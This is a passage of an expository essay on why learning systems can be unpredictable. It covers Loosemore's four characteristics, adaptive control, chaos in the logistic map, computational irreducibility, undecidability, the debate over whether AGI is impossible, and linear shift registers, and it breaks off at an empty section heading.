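# Sources of Unpredictability in Learning Systems: Memory, Adaptation and Non-linearity

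## What is the claim, and what do memory, adaptation and non-linearity mean?

A learning system is a machine, program or organism whose way of responding changes with experience. How well people can predict its behaviour, and whether its designers can choose that behaviour in advance, are questions for mathematics and engineering as much as for artificial intelligence (AI). In April 2008, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore claimed on his blog that four characteristics are enough to make a system impossible for anyone to understand. The text survives in messages to a mailing list on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

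Loosemore called the four characteristics memory, development, identity and nonlinearity, and gave a test for each. A mechanism has memory if stored information about what it was doing fifteen minutes ago, or a million years ago, affects what it does now. It has development if it changes its character over time, or adapts. Identity is present if the result of an interaction depends on which individuals take part, and not only on their type. Nonlinearity is present if the functions that describe the behaviour are "deeply nonlinear". Loosemore wrote that physics and engineering contain no system that people understand whose components interact in all four ways, and that no engineer had ever tried to make an artificial system of this kind conform to an overall behaviour chosen beforehand.

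The claim is based on a search, and the post gave no proof that the four characteristics prevent analysis. A single well-understood counterexample would disprove the claim as worded. People objected within hours, and Loosemore narrowed the claim to general intelligences that run on their own for a lifetime.

Of the four, identity matters least to predictability. It means that a modeller needs a separate description for each individual, such as each trader in a market, whereas one description would serve for every electron. That multiplies the quantities to track, but traders differ because of their stored histories or personal ways of responding, and memory and development already cover both.

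### The argument behind the claim

Loosemore had set out this reasoning before the blog post, in *The Relevance of Complex Systems* (2005), a message to another mailing list. It considers many simple, nearly identical elements that are connected, exchange messages and adapt. Loosemore wrote that the whole usually behaves chaotically and sometimes locks into one state, but that an interesting subset shows orderly large-scale behaviour. He reserved the term "complex system" for this subset, whose global regularities do not appear to be mathematically derivable from the local rules that govern the elements.

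In *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology* (2007), published in the proceedings of a 2006 workshop on AGI, Loosemore then used this gap to criticise how AI researchers work. Intelligence arguably involves some complexity of this sort. If so, a designer should not expect to derive a machine's overall behaviour from its mechanisms, and would do better to test systematically which mechanisms produce which behaviour. Loosemore returned to the theme in *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto* (2013).

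The standard illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules produce stable blocks, blinking rows and "gliders", which move diagonally across the grid. Anyone can discover these patterns by running the game, but Loosemore asked whether Conway could have started with the patterns he wanted and worked back to rules that generate them. Newton could connect an inverse-square law of gravity to elliptical orbits because a compact derivation links the two. Without such a derivation, Loosemore argued, a designer can use simulation to find out what a given set of rules does, but not which rules to choose.

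The Game of Life fits the list of four characteristics badly. Its cells are interchangeable and its rules never change, so it has neither identity nor development, and each step depends only on the grid one step before. If Life still shows the gap between local rules and global behaviour, a system can have that gap without adapting. This doesn't contradict Loosemore, who called the four characteristics sufficient, not necessary, but the example doesn't show what development adds. Loosemore (2006) did give adaptation a central role in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, where an imaginary complexity theorist reports that whenever people insert adaptive mechanisms into a system, it turns chaotic, dead or complex. The theorist cites no particular systems.

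Other writers on complexity list different features. *Complex Systems* (2015), a one-page manifesto, defines a complex system by its many interrelated parts, the absence of central control and emergent behaviour, and lists nonlinear relationships, memory and adaptation as "optional extras". *Complexity (and/or "Complex Systems")* (1997), a research notebook revised as recently as 2025, emphasises non-linearity and a large number of strongly interacting components. Both stress the number of parts and their interaction, which the 2008 post mentions only in passing, with the word "components". Loosemore conceded elsewhere that no fixed set of features always produces complexity.

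He used "not understood" to mean that nobody can derive the behaviour from the rules. Perfect forecasting is still possible, since a computer that runs Life gets every future grid exactly right. He also did not mean chaos, in which tiny differences between two starting points grow until they ruin a forecast. The 2005 message dismisses chaos theory as irrelevant to AI.

### State, memory and feedback

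The 2008 test questions are too imprecise to show which effects each characteristic has. Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with regulating machines and processes, has more precise terms.

A dynamical system is a set of possible states with a rule that takes each state to the next. The state is everything about the system at one moment that affects what it does next, apart from new inputs. *State-space Models*, an MIT engineering lecture (Frazzoli, 2011), defines the state at time t₁ as the information that, together with the inputs between t₁ and t₂, uniquely predicts the output at t₂.

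Memory is the dependence of present behaviour on stored information about the past. A vending machine has memory because pressing the same button yields a drink or nothing, depending on the coins inserted earlier. The order of the coins does not matter, so the machine's state is a single number, the running total. Memory does not make a system unpredictable in principle, because the present state contains everything about the past that still matters. In practice, prediction can be difficult because the state may consist of billions of numbers or an observer may have no way to read it.

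Feedback is a loop in which a system's output affects its later input. For example, a thermostat might switch the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. Its output warms the room, and the room's temperature is its input. The thermostat also has one bit of memory. At 20 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room crossed last.

Feedback can also supply memory from outside a device. A simpler thermostat with a single threshold stores nothing, but the room temperature it responds to still depends on earlier heating. Whether this counts as the system's memory depends on whether the system is defined to include the room.

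### Adaptation

Adaptation is change, driven by experience, in the rule by which a system responds. Loosemore's word for it was "development". Two equations separate it from ordinary changes of state:

s(t+1) = F(s(t), u(t), θ(t))

θ(t+1) = A(θ(t), s(t), u(t))

Here s is the fast-changing state, u is the input, and θ (theta) is a set of numbers that determine how the system responds. F gives the next state. A gives the next θ, so it describes how experience changes the response. In the thermostat, θ would be the pair of thresholds, 19 and 21. These do not change, so the thermostat does not adapt. A thermostat that recorded when the residents turned the dial and shifted its thresholds in response would be adapting.

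For decades, engineers have built machines that work this way. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Adaptive Control*, describe an adaptive controller as two loops. In the regular feedback loop, the controller compares the output of the "plant" (the machine or process it controls) with the desired value and corrects any error. A second loop adjusts the controller's parameters. An autopilot of this type would correct the heading in the regular loop and use the second loop to change how hard it steers for a given error.

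### Linearity and its failure

A function f is linear if the response to a sum equals the sum of the responses, f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), and multiplying the input by a number multiplies the response by the same number, f(ax) = a·f(x). A function is non-linear if it fails either condition. For example, f(x) = 3x is linear, while f(x) = x² is non-linear because f(1 + 2) is 9 but f(1) + f(2) is 5.

A linear system can have memory. eCampusOntario's *State-space models of linear dynamical systems* gives the general form as x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where x is the state, u is the input, and A and B are fixed tables of numbers (this A is unrelated to the adaptation rule above). Each new state depends on the one before, so past states and inputs can affect later states. Because the system is linear, an engineer can work out the effects of the starting state and each input separately, then add them.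 This method fails in a non-linear system because the effect of one input may depend on all the others.

In an exchange quoted in the 2005 message, Loosemore wrote that people who appreciate complex systems use "non-linear" to mean equations that no mathematical trick will solve, not merely anything that isn't a straight line. But if "deeply nonlinear" means "intractable", the claim that nobody understands such systems comes close to repeating its own premise. The mathematical definition avoids this circularity, but it also includes many systems that are easy to understand, such as a thermostat, which is non-linear because its output jumps from off to on at a threshold.

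### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Without the non-linear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, just as doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six.

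Training is the procedure that sets the weights. The computer runs the network on an example, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Suppose a "network" consists of one weight w, which starts at 0, and its output is w·x. For the input x = 2 the desired output is 6, so the right weight is 3. With half the squared error as the loss, the rule for each step is

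w(t+1) = w(t) − η·x·(w(t)·x − 6)

where η (eta) is the step size. At η = 0.1 the weight moves from 0 to 1.2, then to 1.92, and each step removes two fifths of the remaining distance to 3. Training is a feedback loop too: the present weights determine the error, and the error determines the next weights.

Training a network bears on Loosemore's question about Conway, because the engineer does start with examples of the desired behaviour. The engineer then repeatedly corrects the weights until they produce that behaviour, without deriving them. The examples don't determine how the network will behave on inputs unlike them.

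The table places four systems by the properties they have.

| System | Memory | Adaptation | Non-linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formula that adds a column | No | No | No |
| Thermostat with separate on and off temperatures | Yes, one bit | No | Yes |
| Trained network with fixed weights, one input at a time | None from one input to the next | No | Yes |
| Network in training | Yes, in the weights | Yes | Yes |

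Some of these entries depend on details. A spreadsheet formula that multiplies one cell by another is non-linear. A network with fixed weights gains memory if its output becomes part of its next input, as when a language model writes a text piece by piece. The fixed weights are also a record of past training, so "no memory" is correct only if we count from the end of training. After that, a network that handles each input separately retains nothing from the inputs it processes.

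### Adaptation as a kind of memory

Memory and adaptation are hard to separate in a network during training. Everything the network retains from one example to the next is in its weights, which are also what it changes as it adapts.

This holds in general. Nothing in the mathematics requires s and θ to stay apart. Put them together as one larger state, z = (s, θ), and the two equations become one:

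z(t+1) = G(z(t), u(t))

The rule G never changes, so a system that seemed to rewrite its own rule can be described as one with a fixed rule and a larger memory, part of which governs how the rest responds. Control theorists sometimes use this kind of description. *Slow Timescale Adaptive Control for Multiple Timescale Systems* (2024) combines the system's state, the controller's running estimate of the unknown parameters and other quantities into a single vector. Bernhardsson and Åström go further and describe a "hyperstate", which is a joint probability distribution over states and parameters. They call the resulting method conceptually very interesting and, unfortunately, very complicated.

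We keep θ separate from the state because the two usually change at different speeds. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) analysed adaptive systems on the assumption that the parameters vary slowly compared with the state, which lets an analyst treat the two on separate time scales. They also assumed that the underlying linear system is stable, so that disturbances die out by themselves. Slow adaptation in their sense is meant to track gradual changes in a stable process, not to stabilise an unstable one. Where parameters change as fast as the state, the distinction between "what the system is doing" and "how the system responds" is only a choice of labels.

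Adaptation usually makes a system non-linear as well. The rule s(t+1) = θ(t)·s(t) is linear when θ is fixed at 0.5, and it halves s at every step. If θ can vary and counts as part of the state, the rule is non-linear because it multiplies one part of the state by another. For example, if s = 4 and θ = 0.5, the next s is 2. Doubling both starting values makes the next s 8, whereas a linear rule would give 4. A system can remain linear if it only adds θ, as when a controller gradually builds up a constant correction, though some engineers would hesitate to call such a system adaptive.

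An experimenter therefore cannot vary memory, adaptation and non-linearity independently. A system cannot have adaptation without memory, because a changed rule is itself a trace of the past, and this rules out two of the eight combinations in which the three properties could be present or absent. This makes it harder to work out how much each property contributes to unpredictability. An obvious test for adaptation is to run a system twice, once with θ free to change and once with θ frozen, and compare how well someone can forecast each run. The result may depend on the value at which the experimenter freezes θ. A neural network with its weights from before training is a very different system from the same network with its weights from after training, so the measured effect of adaptation may be large in one case and almost zero in the other.

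## In what sense can a deterministic system be unpredictable?

A forecast can aim to predict a system's exact state at a given step, the probabilities of various states, or only whether the system ever stops. A system may be easy to predict in one of these respects and practically impossible to predict in another. Anyone comparing forecasts of a system whose rule can change with forecasts of the same system under a fixed rule must therefore first decide what the forecaster has to get right.

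A system is deterministic if its present state and inputs fix its next state. Anyone who knew the state, the inputs and the rule exactly, and had unlimited time to calculate, could work out the state at any later step. Real forecasters measure with some error and have limited time. "Unpredictable" can therefore mean at least six things, depending on which limit matters and what question the forecaster asks.

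### Sensitivity to the starting state

A system is sensitive to its starting state if very small differences between two starts can grow until the two runs look nothing alike. The popular example is a butterfly in Argentina whose wingbeat leads to a tornado in Texas three weeks later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* calls the mathematical property "somewhat old news". An experimenter can test for this sensitivity by running the system twice from nearly equal starting states and measuring the gap between the runs.

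A standard example is the logistic map, a rule for a single number x between 0 and 1:

x(t+1) = 4·x(t)·(1 − x(t))

Biologists have used rules of this form as simple models of an animal population, where x is the population as a fraction of the largest possible size. A small population almost quadruples in a step, and a very crowded one collapses. Here are two runs that start 0.01 apart.

| Step | Start at 0.51 | Start at 0.52 | Gap |
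|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5100 | 0.5200 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.9996 | 0.9984 | 0.0012 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.0064 | 0.0048 |
| 3 | 0.0064 | 0.0254 | 0.0190 |
| 4 | 0.0254 | 0.0990 | 0.0736 |
| 6 | 0.3567 | 0.9180 | 0.5613 |
| 10 | 0.5305 | 0.9958 | 0.4653 |

After ten steps the values are about 0.530 and 0.996. The gap between them shrank to about an eighth of its size in the first step, then roughly quadrupled in each of the next three. Once the gap was comparable to the whole range, it could only fluctuate, because two numbers between 0 and 1 are never more than 1 apart.

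The growth of a tiny gap in one step depends on the slope of the rule, 4 − 8x, which is zero at x = 0.5 and close to 4 or −4 at the ends of the range. The Lyapunov exponent, λ (lambda), averages this growth over a very long run. For a rule f with slope f′, it is

λ = average of ln |f′(x(t))|

Very small differences grow on average when λ is positive and shrink when it is negative. For the logistic map, λ is ln 2, or about 0.693. This follows from substituting x = sin²φ, where φ (phi) is an angle, which gives 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²φ cos²φ = sin²(2φ). Each step therefore doubles the angle and any small error in it.

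The exponent gives an estimate of the prediction horizon, which is the time for which a forecast stays within a chosen error. Suppose someone measures the start with an error ε (epsilon) and can tolerate an error Δ (delta). After n steps the error is typically about ε·e^(λn). Setting that equal to Δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(Δ/ε) / λ

A starting error of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to order one, the size of the whole range, after ln(10¹⁰)/ln 2, or about 33 steps. An instrument a thousand times more precise reduces the starting error to 10⁻¹³ but extends the horizon only to about 43 steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. To forecast a hundred steps, the forecaster would need to know the starting value to about 30 decimal places.

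The formula describes typical behaviour, and a particular forecast may do better or worse. Charlotte Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, stresses that the exponent is an average over an infinite run for infinitely small errors. It does not predict how a real error will change over the next few steps. In many chaotic systems, errors shrink for a while in some regions, as in the first row of the table above. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, make the same objection and settle for a qualitative definition, under which small changes in the starting state might eventually lead to significantly different behaviour.

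### When the past stops mattering

Chaos is usually defined as bounded, deterministic behaviour in which very small differences grow exponentially. Werndl asked what kind of unpredictability is unique to chaotic systems among deterministic ones, and concluded that it cannot be growing error. The rule x(t+1) = 2·x(t) has the same Lyapunov exponent as the logistic map, but it is not chaotic because its values grow without bound. For example, two bank balances of £100 and £101 that double every decade move further apart in pounds but always differ by one per cent.

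In her view, the answer still fails if we add the condition that the system stays within bounds. Two runners with very slightly different speeds on a circular track will eventually be on opposite sides of it. A small error in the starting speed therefore makes a long-range forecast of position unreliable, even though the runners' motion is perfectly regular.

Her own answer is probabilistic. Let A be what someone knows about the state now, for example that a population is below half its maximum, and let B be an event n steps later. A is practically irrelevant to B if learning A hardly changes the probability of B:

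|p(B given A) − p(B)| < ε

where ε is now the smallest difference in probability that anyone cares about. A system is "mixing" if this holds for every such A and B once n is large enough. Mixing resembles a drop of ink spreading through a glass of water until every part of the glass contains its share. Werndl proposes that chaos simply is mixing, and that its novelty lies in the fact that all sufficiently old information becomes irrelevant. She supports the definition by going through the main families of systems that mathematicians agree to call chaotic or non-chaotic and checking that it sorts them correctly. For some families she has to rely on conjecture or numerical evidence, since nobody has proved that they mix.

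The logistic map does mix, and the angle φ shows how fast. If x is below 0.5, φ is between 0 and 45 degrees. Doubling the angle stretches that interval to the whole range, 0 to 90 degrees, so someone who knows only that this year's population is below half the maximum knows nothing about next year's. The exact starting angle determines every later population, but someone who knows only which of 1,024 equal slices contains it knows nothing about the population ten years later.

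What remains is the long-run distribution, which mathematicians know exactly for this map. If angles are spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees, then doubling them, and folding back any that pass 90, leaves them spread evenly. Translated back into x, this gives the density

1 / (π·√(x(1 − x)))

Almost every run follows the same distribution of values in the long term. One exception is a run that starts at exactly 0.75, which stays there. A typical run spends about 20 per cent of its time below 0.1, 20 per cent above 0.9, and only 6 per cent between 0.45 and 0.55. A forecaster who cannot predict the value at step 1,000 can therefore still give the correct probability that it falls within a given range.

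Such odds count as a prediction. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) argues that prediction always comes in degrees, and illustrates this with the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting. For yes-or-no events, it runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for forecasts that are always certain and always wrong. A forecaster who is right on 60 per cent of days scores 0.48 when claiming 60 per cent confidence and 0.66 when claiming 90 per cent. The best available forecast of whether a distant x will be below 0.5 is 50 per cent, which scores 0.5, while guessing with full confidence would score 1 on average.

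### Computational irreducibility

Some chaotic systems have later states that are quick to calculate. In the logistic map, each step doubles the angle φ, so the formula x(n) = sin²(2ⁿ·φ(0)) gives the thousandth value without the 999 before it. However, the formula needs the starting angle φ(0) to about a thousand binary digits. In other systems, a forecaster may know the starting state and the rule perfectly and still have no way to find a later state much faster than by running the system. Stephen Wolfram developed this idea, called computational irreducibility, in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*.

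Unlike an irreducible process, a reducible one can be computed with shortcuts. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives the example of a bacterium that divides in two every generation. A program that adds one for every division needs more than a million additions to reach generation 20. A program that doubles the total each generation needs 20 steps, and one that calculates 2²⁰ by repeated squaring needs even fewer.

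Wolfram's favourite candidates for computational irreducibility are cellular automata, such as the Game of Life. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so a rule must cover eight combinations, and there are 256 possible rules. Under some rules the row soon becomes uniform or repeats itself, and a short formula predicts it. Other rules produce patterns for which nobody has found a formula. According to the MathWorld encyclopedia entry *Computational Irreducibility*, Wolfram holds that practically every system whose behaviour is not obviously simple is irreducible.

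Showing that a system is irreducible requires proving that no faster method exists, and failing to find one is weak evidence. Tabatabaei Ghomi complains that Wolfram neither proves his claim nor explains exactly what counts as a step. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) tried to fix this with a formal definition in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. Roughly, a process is irreducible if no method of computing its nth state scales better with n than computing each state in turn, and every other method has to pass through close approximations of all the states in between.

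Even proven irreducibility would limit prediction less than the word suggests. A growth rate describes what happens as n tends to infinity, so a method with no advantage in growth rate may still be faster over any period that interests us. Someone with a copy of the system and a faster computer can also predict the original by running the copy ahead of it. Irreducibility applies to exact states, and Israeli and Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that some irreducible automata become predictable when an observer groups neighbouring cells into blocks and tracks only a summary of each block. This works even for rule 110, which can carry out any computation if given the right starting row. In one such summary, all the blocks soon take the same value and keep it, which is easy to predict but contains little information. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility rules out prediction only for all cases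 at once, over infinite time or with infinite precision. This is logically correct, but it does not guarantee that every irreducible system has a useful coarse description, and where one exists, someone still has to find it.

### Undecidability

A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers every question in the class correctly. The original example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input.

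Alan Turing's argument from the 1930s works by contradiction. Suppose a program H always correctly predicts whether a given program will stop on a given input. Then a programmer could write a second program, D, which reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If H predicts that it would stop, D loops forever; otherwise D stops. When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong about D, so no such H exists.

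Mathematicians show that questions about another system are undecidable by encoding arbitrary programs in its states, so that an algorithm for predicting the system would also solve the halting problem. They have done this for several simple dynamical systems, which the next section describes.

Undecidability applies to a whole class of questions, so each particular question may still have a correct answer. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that different algorithms may together settle a broad range of cases. Undecidability also doesn't apply to questions with a time limit. Whether a program stops within a million steps is decidable, because one can run it for that many steps and check. In *What Is Ruliology?*, Wolfram similarly says that finding out what one case of a rule does may take an irreducible amount of work, while a question about infinite time may be formally undecidable.

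### Variation between runs

People also call a system unpredictable when it gives different results under what look like the same conditions. *Unpredictability, Information, and Chaos*, by Caves and Schack, equates unpredictability with not knowing which of several alternatives is the actual one, a definition that fits this case well. The test is to repeat the run many times and count the different outcomes.

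A deterministic system always produces the same result from the same state, rule and inputs. If the result varies when these seem to be the same, either something random is affecting it or the observer has missed part of the state or the input. For example, the two-threshold thermostat looks erratic at 20 degrees to an observer who does not know about its one bit of memory.

Sensitivity can turn differences that nobody would normally record into visible variation. The expressions 4x(1 − x) and 4x − 4x² are algebraically equal, but a computer that stores about 16 decimal digits rounds them slightly differently. By the horizon formula, two programs that iterate the two versions should diverge after about 53 steps. Similar effects contribute to the variation between runs of a language model, and a later section gives measurements.

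### The designer's surprise

A designer may know every rule in a system and still be unable to predict the general character of its behaviour, such as whether it will settle down, repeat itself, or produce moving structures like the gliders in Conway's Game of Life. This kind of prediction is less specific than forecasting an exact state or exact odds.

It can be hard to predict an automaton's behaviour just by looking at its rule. Of the 256 rules, rules 108 and 110 agree on seven of the eight colour combinations. They differ only for a white cell with a white left neighbour and a black right neighbour, which stays white under rule 108 and turns black under rule 110. Yet Tabatabaei Ghomi lists rule 108 among those with simple periodic behaviour, while rule 110 can carry out any computation.

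This kind of surprise depends on the person and on what people have already tried. For example, anyone can now look up how rule 110 behaves. To measure surprise fairly, an experimenter would ask designers to write down their expectations before the first run and then compare them with the result. Wolfram reports that after 40 years of studying simple rules, he still finds many that seem sure to behave one way until some case does something completely different. He does not report how often his expectations were right. Wolfram's *Towards a Theory of Bugs* treats programming errors as a form of the same surprise.

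He attributes the surprise to computational irreducibility, but the two are less closely connected than that suggests. An irreducible system can have an obvious general character, such as continuing to look like random noise. A designer can also be surprised by a reducible system if they haven't thought of the shortcut for predicting it.

### Predicting without understanding, and the reverse

The logistic map is very well understood, yet mathematicians cannot predict its value at step 100 from any realistic measurement of its starting value. They know its formula, Lyapunov exponent and long-run distribution, and they can explain why forecasts fail and after how many steps.

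Babylonian astronomers forecast lunar eclipses without a physical model of the Moon's motion, using a cycle of about 18 years that they found in their records. Similarly, a neural network fitted to enough data can predict reliably, but Stein and Raidl note that people do not know which real-world patterns it has encoded. Such a model is risky to use outside the range of its data, because its past success does not show whether the pattern it relies on continues there.

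Loosemore's claim was about deriving behaviour from rules, so a record of good forecasts does not refute it, and a failure to forecast details does not support it.

It can be possible to predict the result of a chess game without being able to predict the moves. A club player facing one of the best chess programs can be almost certain of losing. Under the Elo rating system, a gap of 800 points gives the stronger side an expected score of 99 per cent. But the club player cannot predict the program's moves. If she could, she could play as well as it does by making the move it would make in her position.

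This reverses the pattern of chaos, in which only the near future is predictable. The club player cannot predict the program's next move, but she can predict that it will win, because it selects moves that lead to a win and will find another way if the first one fails. Her forecast depends on knowing what the program is good at achieving, so she could not make one in the same way for a system whose goal is unknown or that has no stable goal. The moves are unpredictable to her, but someone with a copy of the program and the same settings could predict them by running it.

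### Can engineers build what they cannot model?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a much stronger claim than Loosemore's. They argue that nobody will ever engineer an AGI, or even a machine with the general cognitive performance of a crow. They say the only way to build an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. The brain is a complex system, and they say no such model of a complex system is possible.

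They mean impossible for mathematical reasons, which they distinguish from impossible with today's technology and impossible under the laws of physics. Their example is the halting problem.

William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith never supply a proof of the kind Turing gave. He separates two meanings of "cannot". The "epistemic" one is that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems, and the "logical" one is that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical version, he says, but their evidence is that present methods fail. They also argue that a solution would take a discovery more far-reaching than calculus, and that Feynman and Heisenberg thought such a discovery would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and observes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not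 have imagined calculus either. His argument is the stronger one, because a long record of failure is a reason to expect more failure but does not make something mathematically impossible.

He also notices that Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model well enough for use in technology. That makes their premise about complex systems true almost by definition, so they still have to show that the brain, or the part of its functioning that matters for intelligence, is complex in this demanding sense.

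His other main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith ask for a perfect model when a partial one might do. Humans get by with incomplete models of the world, and a model that left nothing out would be too unwieldy to use. This is only partly fair to the book, because Landgrebe and Smith define an AGI as coping with the world about as adequately as humans do, which is well short of perfectly. They reject partial models for a separate reason. In a passage Rapaport quotes, they write that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, since its results "will deviate exponentially from reality".

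The logistic map shows why that argument fails in general. An approximate model of the map deviates exponentially and loses track of the state within a few dozen steps, yet it can still give very nearly the right odds indefinitely. Landgrebe and Smith could respond that the map is too easy. They hold that complex systems are "non-ergodic", meaning that modelling them by averaging over space and time loses information. A system whose rule keeps changing may indeed have no fixed long-run distribution. This is their best reply, but it counts against only one way of modelling.

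The argument's weakest assumption is that engineers need a predictive model of intelligence before they can build it. Engineers train neural networks without first writing down equations for the brain or for conversation, and they can even control some chaotic systems whose long-term behavior they cannot predict. Landgrebe and Smith also maintained that it was impossible even to begin collecting the data a network would need to respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. A year later, Rapaport replied that ChatGPT arguably did respond in this way, though he denied that it understood what it wrote.

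Part of the argument still holds, since people can build a system without a predictive model and then be unable to guarantee what it will do. Landgrebe and Smith say that for self-driving cars we need the reliability of a mathematical proof and cannot have it. Rapaport answers that human drivers are not perfect either, and that we should look at the total number of serious accidents. That is a reasonable standard for cars, because there are many journeys and people can correct the design after a crash. It is much less reassuring for a failure that has never happened before and would be unacceptable even once.

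### The sense that Loosemore needs

Loosemore claimed that nobody can design a system with his four characteristics by working back from a chosen overall behaviour to the rules. This claim does not depend on sensitivity to the starting state, as he said when he dismissed chaos theory. An engineer who wanted a device that visits the ends of its range more often than the middle could confidently choose the logistic map, and would not need to know its value at step 100. The claim does not depend on variation between runs either, since the Game of Life always does the same thing from the same starting grid.

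Irreducibility is closer to what he had in mind. If the only way to learn what a rule does is to run it, a designer has to search for rules by trial and error. But irreducibility concerns exact states, and designers usually care about much coarser properties. Undecidability would provide a theorem that no algorithm can determine, for every set of rules, whether the resulting behaviour has some desired property. But designers don't need such an algorithm, because they need only one set of rules that works and a reason to trust it. Programmers similarly write programs that stop, despite the halting problem, by using constructions they can prove will stop, such as "repeat this ten times".

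Loosemore's argument therefore requires a strong form of the designer's surprise. For every system with the characteristics he describes, or at least every one that matters, it must be impossible to tell from the rules what general kind of behaviour will result. This must also remain true as people learn more about such systems, since otherwise it describes only the present state of knowledge, like the "epistemic" version of Landgrebe and Smith's claim. Neither irreducibility nor undecidability establishes this. The evidence has to come from comparing what the designers of particular systems could say in advance with what those systems then did.

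## What do memory and non-linearity do, separately and together?

It is simplest to look for that evidence in systems whose rule never changes, because adaptation cannot make them hard to forecast. Some of these systems have memory but are linear, some are non-linear but have no memory, and many are non-linear and have memory. Even a linear system's output can look random, so appearance is a poor guide to predictability.

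### Linear systems with memory

The rule x(t+1) = x(t) − x(t−1) subtracts the previous value from the current one. Starting from 1, 1, it gives 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, repeating every six steps. With a plus sign, the rule gives the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, which soon grow by about 62 per cent a step. Both rules are linear and need a memory of two numbers. A linear rule with a larger memory can combine many oscillations, each of which may grow, shrink or keep its size, but the result is still their sum.

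A finite linear system cannot be chaotic, however large its memory. Suppose two runs of x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) receive the same inputs but start from slightly different states. Subtracting one run from the other cancels the inputs, so the gap d between them obeys

d(t+1) = A·d(t)

The gap therefore changes in the same way wherever the two runs are. If it grows exponentially, it keeps growing, so at least one run must eventually leave any bounds we set. If both runs stay within bounds, the gap may widen at first, but only by a limited factor, which is the same for tiny gaps as for large ones. This rules out chaos, because a small enough gap never grows to the size of the whole range.

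*Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) gives stable linear systems as an example of predictable systems. In these systems, the gap between trajectories that start from different states eventually shrinks to zero, so a forecast made from a wrong starting state becomes more accurate over time.

### A linear rule with random-looking output

A shift register is a row of cells that each hold one bit. At every step it outputs the bit at one end, moves the others along, and fills the empty cell with a sum of some of the old bits. Here is a rule for four cells:

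s(n+4) = s(n+1) + s(n) mod 2

"Mod 2" means that 1 + 1 counts as 0. If the first four bits are 1, 0, 0, 0, the output is

1 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1

and then the same fifteen bits again. The sequence has eight ones and seven zeros in no obvious order. Four bits have 16 possible states, and the register passes through all of them before it repeats, except for 0000, which never changes.

An observer who knows only that the register has four cells can work out the rule from eight successive bits. The rule must have the form

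s(n+4) = a·s(n+3) + b·s(n+2) + c·s(n+1) + d·s(n) mod 2

where a, b, c and d are each 0 or 1. Each of the last four bits in the stretch 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 gives one equation.

| Bit | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 1 = 0·a + 0·b + 0·c + 1·d | d = 1 |
| Sixth | 0 = 1·a + 0·b + 0·c + 0·d | a = 0 |
| Seventh | 0 = 0·a + 1·b + 0·c + 0·d | b = 0 |
| Eighth | 1 = 0·a + 0·b + 1·c + 0·d | c = 1 |

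This is the rule we started with. Other stretches of eight bits give messier equations but the same answer. Elwyn Berlekamp published a fast procedure for solving equations of this kind in 1968, as part of a method for correcting errors in transmitted data. A year later James Massey showed that it finds the shortest linear register that could have produced a given sequence. For a register with L cells, 2L successive bits are enough to recover the rule. A register with 100 cells can run for about 10³⁰ steps before it repeats, but an observer needs only 200 successive bits to predict the rest.

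The register is linear only in arithmetic mod 2. In ordinary arithmetic, the mod-2 sum of two bits x and y is x + y − 2xy, which is non-linear because it contains a product. A statistician who treated the bits as ordinary numbers and looked for correlations between pairs of them would find almost none. So whether a system counts as linear, and how hard it seems to predict, can depend on how someone describes it.

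The proof that linear systems cannot be chaotic also depends on the arithmetic, because it assumes that a gap can grow without limit. The logistic map doubles an angle. Doubling is linear in arithmetic where angles wrap round at 180 degrees, but it is still chaotic because the wrapping keeps every gap bounded.

Even in ordinary arithmetic, a linear system can be chaotic if its state is infinite. In 1969 the mathematician Stefan Rolewicz studied a rule that takes an endless list of numbers, deletes the first and multiplies the rest by a constant. Let the constant be 2 and let the list be

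(b₁/2, b₂/4, b₃/8, …)

where each b is 0 or 1. One step turns this into (b₂/2, b₃/4, b₄/8, …). The numbers never exceed one half. But if two lists first differ in the twentieth place, the difference there is about one millionth, and it doubles at each step until it reaches the front. Every value that appears was in the list from the start, so a forecaster with only the first twenty entries has nothing to go on after twenty steps.

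### Non-linear functions without memory

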